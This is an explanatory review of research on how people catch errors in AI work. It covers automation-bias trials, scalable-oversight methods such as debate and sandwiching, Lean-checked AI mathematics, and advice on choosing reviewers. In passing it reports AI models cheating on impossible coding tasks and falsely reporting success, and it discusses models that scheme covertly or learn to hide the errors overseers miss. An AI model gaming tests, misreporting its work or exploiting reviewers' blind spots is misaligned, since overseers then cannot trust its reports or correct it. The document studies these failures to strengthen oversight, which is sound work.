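In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues studied a task closer to a reviewer's job. Three scientists with 15 to 40 years of research experience checked AI answers to questions about their own papers, and a specialist in language models also assessed the answers. One answer described how a team had tested an array of microphones. The specialist and the scientist both noted that important details were missing, but the scientist also noticed that the answer had the tests in the wrong order.

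Ten more scientists then checked answers about their own papers. They noticed incorrect and incomplete answers without help, but a list of common AI errors seemed to help them find problems they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations. This suggests that each kind of knowledge helps people find errors they would miss with only the other. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a small qualitative study with a single AI specialist. Scientists also know their own papers far better than most reviewers know the work they check.

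Professionals trained in how AI fails can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

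Doctors given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial included no untrained doctors, so we can't tell whether the training was useless or whether doctors without it would have done much worse.

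A later trial tested whether more specific warnings help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial tested the two cues together, but a warning about a particular answer is probably more useful than a reminder that AI makes mistakes. However, the other models did part of the checking, so the result is weak evidence of the doctors' own ability to find errors.

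People who know little about the field may notice the AI's influence without knowing whether it helps them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students who had not yet started clinical placements. AI improved the accuracy of 65 students and worsened that of 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same.

Three studies measured both experience with AI and experience in the field in the same people: Dissanayake and colleagues' coding tasks, Kaufman and colleagues' assertion test, and the chest X-ray experiment with 140 radiologists. Experience with AI made no detectable difference in any of them, while people with more Python skill fixed more silent defects. But all three mostly measured how much people had used AI, so they don't rule out a benefit from practice correcting its work with feedback.

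In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) sorted 85 people into four groups by self-rated knowledge of home energy use and of AI, a design that can test whether AI experience helps more when someone also knows the field. Participants questioned GPT-4o about a household's energy data and chose five ways to reduce the household's energy use. The groups differed significantly on only one of 20 measures, the rate at which they identified appliances, and AI knowledge accounted for that difference.

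That is very weak evidence that AI knowledge helps. With 20 independent measures, at least one would look significant about 64% of the time even if the groups were identical. Jung and colleagues suggest that AI evens out differences in expertise, but a lack of significant differences among 85 people doesn't establish this. They also planted no errors, so the experiment measured how people use AI advice, not how well they check it.

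The table shows which combinations researchers have tested, including what Russell and colleagues' small groups add.

| | Experienced or trained with AI | Little experience with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the field well | Recognition: five people did very well. Errors: wrong advice still misled AI-trained doctors. | Recognition: three writers and editors belonged to a group that scored near chance. Errors: no clear test. |
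| Knows little about the field | Recognition: one finance worker belonged to the same group. Errors: one AI specialist missed a wrong sequence of events. | No clear test of either. |

Many experienced professionals have taken part in studies of AI advice and post-editing, but it is often unclear whether they had experience with AI. The most useful new experiment would give the same planted errors to equally skilled professionals with and without practice in correcting AI work. For now, the case for putting AI experience ahead of field knowledge rests almost entirely on evidence about telling AI-generated work from human work. For finding errors of substance, the limited evidence leans towards field knowledge.

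### How long knowledge of AI failure lasts

OpenAI released a new model, o1-pro, while Russell and colleagues were running their experiments. None of their five successful participants had used a model like it, yet four of them recognised its articles as AI-generated about as well as before. The fifth had recognised 86.7% of GPT-4o's articles but only 16.7% of o1-pro's, and none when the researchers told the model how to avoid typical signs of AI. This person had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

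Other clues also disappeared. Nearly two thirds of GPT-4o's articles included someone called Emily or Sarah, but o1-pro tended to use the names of real people. The five participants relied on different clues, which probably explains why their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles across all the experiments. A team of reviewers may therefore cope with a new model better than any one member.

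Detection software has the same problem. In *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026), a detector recognised 99.6% of answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 82.7% of those by the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro. In *SnapJudge* (2026), the commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged at most a quarter of the passages of mathematical writing by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. An earlier version had done as well as Russell and colleagues' participants on ordinary articles, but mathematical writing may be harder to classify whichever model produced it.

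The researchers' own detectors also did worse on the two new models, but relatively few new examples helped. After the researchers added 1,150 passages, about 1.5% of the training data, one detector's success on GPT-6 Astra's proofs rose from 27% to 65%. People might also need only a little practice with each new model, though they don't learn the way software does.

People can remember such clues for months. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), participants were trained to look for typical flaws in AI-generated faces, and their accuracy was stable five months later. Faces from newer models were not always harder to recognise as AI-generated. Training on the flaws of one model worked better than general training, but it presumably also goes out of date sooner.

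These studies all concern recognition, so they don't show how long knowledge of AI's factual or logical errors stays useful. Knowledge of the field should go out of date more slowly than knowledge of AI's errors. Whichever model writes the code, a refund still has to reduce the member's total, and the scientist will still know the order in which her team tested its microphones.

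## What plans for overseeing stronger AI assume about expert judges

The scientist who checked an AI's account of her own experiment knew more about the experiment than the AI did. Research on scalable oversight prepares for the opposite case, in which an AI system knows more than anyone who could check it. The methods are meant to extend human judgement, but they still rely on experts and rest on testable assumptions about them.

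### Where experts come in

AI companies train their models partly by having people rate the output, then adjusting the model to produce more of what they rated highly. Specialised work needs expert raters, and this method assumes that they rate correct work above incorrect work, even when the incorrect work is well presented. If experts regularly overlook some kind of error, training rewards answers containing that error as much as correct ones. It may even reward them more, because an answer can look better when a gap in it is hidden than when the gap is acknowledged.

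Experts also set the standard in *sandwiching*, a kind of experiment that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed in 2021. The AI's ability at the task is sandwiched between that of lay people and that of experts. The lay people get some form of help in judging the AI's answers, and experts then score their judgments. For example, lay people might decide which of an AI's medical answers to accept, and doctors would mark their decisions. If the lay people come close to the doctors' standard, the same kind of help might one day let doctors supervise an AI that is better than they are.

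Such an experiment assumes that expert verdicts are accurate enough to score the method against. It also assumes that help that works for lay people overseeing a moderately capable AI will work for experts overseeing a very capable one, which is much harder to test in advance.

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In a simpler version, one AI points out faults in another's work. The judge has to follow the argument but doesn't have to solve the problem alone. The approach assumes that true arguments persuade a competent judge more often than false ones. If experts share a blind spot, an AI trained to win debates can learn to put its false steps there.

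### How a flawed yardstick misleads

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gives 100 answers and 30 are wrong. Experts recognise 15 of the errors, but they all accept the other 15 because those look plausible. Researchers want to compare two ways of helping lay people check the answers. Method A teaches them the warning signs that experts use. Method B has them look up each claim, which is clumsier but doesn't depend on whether an answer looks right. Nobody rejects a correct answer under either method.

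| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught that experts recognise (of 15) | 14 | 12 |
| Errors caught that experts miss (of 15) | 0 | 12 |
| Agreement with the experts | 99% | 85% |
| Real accuracy | 84% | 94% |

Method A looks nearly perfect, even though it misses more than half of the errors. Method B loses points for every error it catches that the experts missed, because those catches count as false alarms.

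The experts' misses distort the comparison this much because the experts miss the same errors as Method A. If they instead caught 80% of the errors and missed the rest at random, Methods A and B would agree with them about 84% and 90% of the time. The gap would be smaller than the real one, but the better method would still score higher. So when researchers use experts as the standard, they need to know both how much the experts miss and whether the people being tested miss the same things.

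Testing whether experts agree with each other doesn't solve this. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a fairly careful procedure for building an automated AI judge. Researchers first test whether experts can apply the standards consistently, then whether the AI judge reproduces their decisions, aiming for an F1 score above 0.70. F1 combines the share of the judge's flags that the experts agree with and the share of the experts' flags that the judge also raised. In the invented example, the experts would pass the consistency test because they all miss the same 15 errors. Method A would then score 0.97 against the experts and pass, while Method B would score 0.62 and fail. Against the truth, Method A would score 0.64 and Method B would score 0.89.

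A better standard is an answer that doesn't depend on anyone spotting the AI's mistake. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used questions in law, medicine and an invented language, and domain experts had verified the correct answers. Planted errors also work, though they cover only the kinds of error researchers think to plant.

### The argument that AI errors will get harder to catch

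Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, think expert review will become less reliable. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making AI safe, with people gradually handing over more of the work. Each generation of AI would help produce evidence for an overall safety assessment of the next, which would estimate the probability that the new system is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if none of the AI agents is trying to deceive anyone.

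Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones. People can judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a photograph shows a bus, but their judgement on others is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues put much of safety research in this last group. Researchers can't deploy a dangerous system to see what it does, so they test weaker or safer models and have to judge how far the results apply to the dangerous system.

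Science has usually corrected people's errors on such questions eventually. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But a company that wrongly concludes that an AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the error. Safety researchers also rarely get quick, clear feedback on whether their assessments were right, so their judgments may not pass Kahneman and Klein's test for trusting an expert's intuition.

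Bowkis and colleagues then give several reasons why errors in AI research should be harder to catch than errors in human research.

**Training for approval.** A model that learns from reviewers' ratings should stop making the errors they catch but keep making the ones they miss. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. Recchia and colleagues describe 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges were more inclined to agree with stronger AI advisers. Since the advisers argued for a wrong answer half of the time, the judges became less accurate. These experiments show that a stronger model can be more persuasive when it is wrong, but not that training for approval is the cause. The Japanese students' results also fit the argument, since they corrected a smaller share of the errors in newer machine translations, but those translations came from a new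 kind of system. A cleaner test would train one copy of a model on human ratings and another on verified answers, then have the same reviewers look for errors in the work of both.

AI may make errors that people wouldn't, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Evidence on such errors is mixed. Programmers found the unusual bugs in AI code easier to deal with than the ordinary ones, but lawyers missed quotations that no colleague would have invented. Strange errors seem to be hard to catch mainly when people don't yet know about them. Once they do, someone can write a checklist or a program to find them. The dangerous errors are those nobody has noticed yet, which experiments with planted errors can't include.

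**Shared flaws.** Suppose ten safety tests would each miss a scheming model 30% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail if it is false, that chance is at least 5%. AI agents that share training data and methods may make the same mistakes, and so may the people who review them. This may have happened with the three AI models that marked British psychology assignments, so three models that agree shouldn't count as three independent opinions.

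**Volume.** AI agents can produce much more research than people can, so reviewers will be under pressure to hurry. This may be the least speculative of the reasons, because teachers who had 15 seconds to check each AI grade already had to give up regrading.

A safety argument might rely on concepts that people can't follow, however carefully they check it. This is hard to test with today's safety research, but mathematics now provides something close to a test case.

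Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current AI errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The developers could detect this misleading work. Impossible tasks are convenient tests because any report of success must be wrong. The argument is therefore a forecast about harder work, and it seems plausible. It is strongest for work where nobody can find out afterwards who was right.

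### Judging an AI that is usually right

People who check a strong AI know that it is right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues studied how this knowledge affects their judgement. In two experiments, they told participants, who mostly lacked specialist knowledge, that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

The first had 192 participants from an online panel. Each answered four questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question alone, discussed it with an OpenAI chatbot from 2023, then answered again. For each person, the researchers chose three questions that the AI got right when asked directly and one that it got wrong. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

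Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the chatbot, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the AI's direct answers. On the questions the AI had got wrong, they reached the right answer in only 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participants had done some real checking, mostly by questioning the chatbot until it contradicted itself. That technique may stop working as models become more consistent.

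Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the AI. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who hadn't read them, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved from first to final answer. The arguments helped on questions where the AI was wrong, perhaps because they gave people a specific disagreement to look into, as a second translation did for the bilingual raters.

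The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

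| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| 53 or so people with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| 53 or so people with its answer and research questions | 73% |
| 10 people with web search only | 73% |

After roughly 16 hours of research each, the people who saw GPT-4's answers did no better than if they had accepted every one. Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and a person who confirms these may then trust the conclusion too.

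The ten people without AI had the same average but varied far more. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have brought both strong and weak researchers closer to its own level. With only ten people, this is weak evidence, but it would matter when choosing reviewers, because seeing the AI's answer might most reduce the accuracy of the people who need it least.

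The research questions probably failed because many of them were poor. Experts thought only about 40% were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave, the group with the questions did slightly worse than the group without them (72% versus 74%). That difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants also earned $15 for each correct answer, though that wave was smaller.

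Recchia and colleagues found no significant effect of medical, legal or invented-language experience. Lawyers may still have done better on the legal questions. The statistical model tested only whether people with legal experience did better across all 48 questions, most of which had nothing to do with law, and it recorded experience only as yes or no. The experiments are good evidence about non-experts, but they don't show how much a specialist's knowledge would have helped.

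In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran a sandwiching-style experiment in which people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed this data, and their findings cast doubt on the encouraging result. On questions of factual knowledge, participants did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that many of them answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

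That strategy can produce high scores without anyone judging the AI's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70% right both on those 40 and on the other 60. If she answers her 40 and defers to the model on the rest, she scores 82, 12 points more than the model alone. If the model improves to 95%, the same strategy scores 97, and her contribution falls to 2 points. An expert knows more of the answers, so her advantage should last longer, but it shrinks in the same way. The reanalysis doesn't explain the other half of Bowman and colleagues' result, which came from questions about long passages of text.

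### Does debate help?

Many experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign it the wrong answer half the time, so judges can't do well by simply trusting it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Weaker AI models acting as judges did not improve.

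The debate group had started about ten points lower, so it had more room to rise, and part of its gain could be a return to normal after an unlucky start. Judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time afterwards. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise had a *p*-value of 1.0, so the result is not evidence of transfer.

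In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who already had strong views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it and were right 70.1% of the time after debates. AI judges that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. That score doesn't measure how much debate improved their accuracy, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that weaker AI judges don't benefit from debate. An AI judge may score well because it knew the answer before the debate began.

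Comparisons with ordinary consultancy, in which the AI is told to argue for a wrong answer half of the time, also overstate debate's advantage. At work, the AI gives the answer it favours, which is usually right, so a judge who trusts it will do quite well. Recchia and colleagues call this "open consultancy" and wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten it with human judges and a leading model. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that, with weak AI judges, debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy overall but did help when the model was wrong. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, arguments for both answers had a similar effect on people. Debate may therefore be most valuable for catching rare errors, even if it barely changes the average score.

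Some researchers want to use debate to produce the training signal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a set-up where a weak judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's case, and its verdict becomes the stronger model's reward. The paper also summarises a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate and a hunt for hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in strength between the overseer and the AI, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

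The scores above don't separate expert judges from novices. An expert should be better at telling which of two confident claims is false, but she is also more likely to start with an opinion, and a debate can't help her if she ignores the arguments. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could show the same debates to specialists and lay people and compare how often each group corrects a wrong answer or abandons a right one.

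### Is checking easier than doing?

One reply to this is that checking work takes less skill than doing it. This is plainly true for some problems. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 is hard, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. If AI work came with evidence of this kind, a reviewer could check it even if the AI was better at the task.

Much work doesn't come with such evidence, so a reviewer has to search for a flaw without knowing whether there is one. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues, who found that language models often fail to show that a subtly wrong program is wrong, even when they can write a correct program for the same problem. The programmers who caught only half of the wrong assertions about short functions had a similar difficulty, though they could probably have written most of those functions themselves.

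Checking is easier when the answer can be confirmed directly, but it can be as hard as doing the work, or harder, when the reviewer has to rule out every possible error. Debate is meant to turn the second kind of check into the first. A good critic identifies the exact step that fails, so the judge only has to look at that step. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that breaking a fuzzy question into parts often leaves parts that are still fuzzy, such as how far one experiment's results apply to a different AI system. Existing methods assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly.

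Another reply is that individual experts don't have to be very accurate, because a group can be much more accurate than its members. If each expert is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of 11 experts is right about 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%.

The calculation changes if the experts share a weakness. Suppose each expert is right 70% of the time on 80 out of 100 questions, but only 20% of the time on the other 20, where the answers contain a kind of error that experts tend to miss. Each expert still averages 60%. A majority vote of 101 such experts will be right on nearly all of the 80 questions and wrong on nearly all of the 20. Adding more experts can't raise the score above 80%, and it makes the wrong verdicts look more certain. Experts need to beat chance on each kind of error, not just on average.

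A group gains most from members who make different mistakes, like the five people who relied on different clues to recognise AI articles. Five reviewers with the same training and habits would probably lose much of that benefit.

Better tools are a more promising answer because they can change what the expert has to judge. Mathematicians spent much of 2026 finding out how much tools can change this.

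### Mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. At one week per manuscript, which is optimistic for research mathematics, one specialist would need almost 14 years to check them all.

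The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. In this small example of shared flaws, a reader who counted the papers as three separate pieces of evidence would have been wrong about all of them at once. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, but it only counts errors found within a day.

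Even specialists read the papers slowly. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She told him the paper "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She had the expertise that a plan for human oversight would call for, but she still couldn't simply read the proof and approve it.

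Part of the trouble was poor writing. Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the same proof and got one, according to *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with another computer scientist. An argument that seems beyond experts may sometimes just need a better explanation.

Mathematicians also had a tool that most reviewers lack, a programming language called Lean in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, about 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn papers did not. If the code is sound, it doesn't matter whether any reviewer can follow the proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November AI produced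 a proof of the hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, too many for a person to check by reading.

Experts still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right thing. A Lean file contains a statement of the theorem as well as its proof, and the statement may not match the paper. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when *n* is 3 or more. Someone could easily write this in Lean using its standard type of natural number, but that type includes zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the Lean statement would be false.

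Lean would accept that statement as meaningful but reject any attempt to prove it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous because it can have a correct proof. Among 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. (OpenAI had never said that it did.) For instance, one paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would have wrongly assumed that the computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

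Comparing the two statements is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, according to Xena, but it can become a large job. For example, AI has produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof is famously long. The definitions behind its statement take up around 5,600 lines, and the writer of the post had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Comparing statements also resembles judging assertions about code, which programmers did badly. Mathematicians who know Lean may well do much better, but it would be worth testing this by planting some faulty statements.

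The software that checks proofs also needs checking. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding bugs in Lean, including in its kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs. Lean now comes with several independent kernels, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect them all. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and proved that it is consistent, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that people used con-leche to check the Riemann proof. He adds that he has not seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug unless asked to.

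So experts stayed in mathematics, but much of their work shifted to comparing statements, running the code on machines large enough to handle it, supervising the building of better checkers, and making results understandable to other people. On the same day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP≠VNP, a famous conjecture about the limits of computation. The next day, Aaronson (2026) explained the conjecture and the strength of each result to his readers in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. All of this work draws on knowledge that mathematicians gained before AI, though many of them would have to learn to read Lean.

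Experts also have to decide which definitions the shared libraries should contain, since every later proof depends on them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

Other fields can copy this only where people can write down exactly what they want. A programmer can sometimes do so, for example by specifying that a refund must reduce a total. Translators and teachers can't formally define what makes a sentence sound natural or an essay good. The safety assessments that worry Bowkis and colleagues are harder still to specify. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether a test on one AI system provides enough evidence about the next.

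## Choosing, training and supporting reviewers

Mathematicians could leave much of the checking to a computer because they could state exactly what a proof had to show. Most organisations have no such tool and still need people to check AI work. A manager who sets up a review has to decide what it is for, who should do it and how, and needs a way to find out if it stops working.

### Step 1: Decide what the review is for

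A reviewer may have to find errors, give a second opinion or judge whether the work suits its purpose. Her catch rate and false alarm rate on AI work matter most if her job is to find errors. When she gives a second opinion, as radiologists do in breast screening, how well she and the AI perform together matters most, though good joint results don't prove that she would catch the AI's failures.

Work can also be accurate and still unfit for its purpose. Sánchez describes an audit of software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software used past spending on a patient to measure how ill the patient was. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software chose too few Black patients. When the auditors simulated a version based on illness itself, the proportion of chosen patients who were Black rose from 17.7%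 to 46.5%. A reviewer who compared each score with the patient's spending would have found little wrong, because the software did what its developers had trained it to do. To catch the problem, the reviewer would have had to ask whether spending was a good measure of illness.

An error can be hard to tell apart from an unsuitable answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants used an AI agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed. Whether the assumption was an error depends on where the family lives, so a reviewer needs to know who the work is for.

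If nobody has settled the purpose of the review, reviewers will probably check different things. One might correct the wording and another question the whole approach, while neither checks the figures. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, the people who checked AI grades asked for a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities.

### Step 2: Try reviewers out on current AI work

The manager should collect recent output from the AI system in use, including errors that slow, careful checking has already found, and add other errors deliberately. Most of the items should be correct. Every candidate then checks the same set, and the manager counts both the errors each candidate catches and the correct items they wrongly flag.

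Seniority is a reasonable way to pick candidates, since experienced translators and radiologists dealt with machine errors better than novices did. But it didn't detectably help programmers judge AI-written assertions, and two people with 15 years in the same job may differ greatly.

A trial will tend to overstate how well people review at work, because they may try harder when they know they are being tested, and errors are usually more common in a trial. The studies of experts and novices also didn't follow reviewers chosen by a trial into their ordinary jobs, so they can't show how much better reviewers chosen this way would do at work.

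Short trials are bad at ranking people. If one candidate catches 14 of 20 errors and another catches 11, luck could easily explain the difference. Each candidate would need to be tested on roughly 90 errors to give a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a reviewer who catches 70% of errors from one who catches 50%. A short trial is better for ruling out clearly weak candidates and seeing which kinds of error each person misses.

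Reviewers need more than the ability to recognise errors. Faas and colleagues cite Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an effective overseer also needs the power to intervene, control over her own actions (she mustn't be exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. A junior doctor who spots every error but can't overrule a consultant would pass the trial and still let errors through.

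Adding a second reviewer helps only if she misses different errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reviewers each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. More generally, if *m* is the share that each misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

$$\text{share missed by both} = m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 28%. The second reviewer reduces the misses from 40% to 28% instead of 16%, which is half the improvement the manager might have expected.

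The trial can reveal this overlap. Each of these reviewers would miss 20 of 50 known errors. They would share about 8 misses if their misses were independent and 14 if the correlation was 0.5. A manager who finds 14 shared misses should look for someone with a different background, since strengths can differ by background. The language-technology researchers who corrected French abstracts were better with technical terms, while the translation group kept closer to the meaning of the source.

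False alarms also add up. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of correct items, independently of each other, and either flag sends an item back, 19% of correct items will go back.

### Step 3: Choose the workflow

A reviewer can form her own view before or after seeing the AI's answer. Judging first keeps the AI from influencing her initial view and leaves a record of what she would have decided alone. This worked well in the German screening study, but there the AI's alerts caught the radiologists' errors.

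The evidence for having reviewers judge the work before seeing the AI's answer is weaker when they have to catch the AI's errors. In one experiment, people who rated teaching videos before seeing the AI's scores still missed many of the errors planted in those scores. In another, wrong AI feedback misled some radiographers who had already given their own answers. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so judging first may have reduced these mistakes without eliminating them. Sánchez suggests that doctors list the possible diagnoses before they consult AI, but notes that nobody has evaluated how this affects diagnosis.

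Reviewers also need time to judge an item before seeing the AI's view, and the people checking AI grades didn't have it. A sensible compromise is to require this step for high-stakes items and a random sample of the rest. Timestamps would show whether reviewers record their own view before they open the AI's.

A better display might help reviewers who start from the AI's answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Microsoft, tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used an agent that can browse the web and run code.

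In the first study, participants had the agent's ordinary record of its steps. The aquarium task ended with a wrong answer in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it used an estimate, and only three of the participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three designs, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Participants' explanations may be more useful. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake such as misreading a price.

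For the third study, the researchers built a display that showed the checklist and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
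| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper does not report how many wrong answers participants caught, but its averages imply the number. They also imply that the small difference in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants rejected with the old display. Participants found errors faster with the new display but did not find more of them, and with so few participants, even the difference in speed could be due to chance.

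Participants' confidence rose most when they were wrong. With the new display, people who had missed an error were about as confident as people who had accepted a right answer (4.8 and 4.7). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed. The display showed a check mark even when the agent had wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. Participants could browse the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the display's benefit. Still, a company that judged the display by its reviewers' speed and confidence would have considered it a success.

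Reviewers need access to sources and tests, but they also need to know what to do with them. The lawyers in the maritime case had a legal database but didn't use it to check the quotations, and some programmers who could have tested for a specific risk ran only generic checks. So an instruction such as "find each quotation in the court's opinion" is better than "check the citations". Specific instructions cover only errors somebody has already thought of, so reviewers should also have some time to follow their own suspicions. If the software keeps a log, a manager can see whether reviewers opened the sources.

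The time available for each item depends on volume, which may grow faster than AI improves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI errors fall from 5% of items to 1% while the volume rises from 1,000 items to 10,000. Errors double from 50 to 100, and reviewers who miss 40% of them will let through 40 instead of 20. A customer who buys one item is better off, because the chance that it contains a missed error has fallen from 2% to 0.4%. But if every missed error can injure someone, there will be twice as many injuries.

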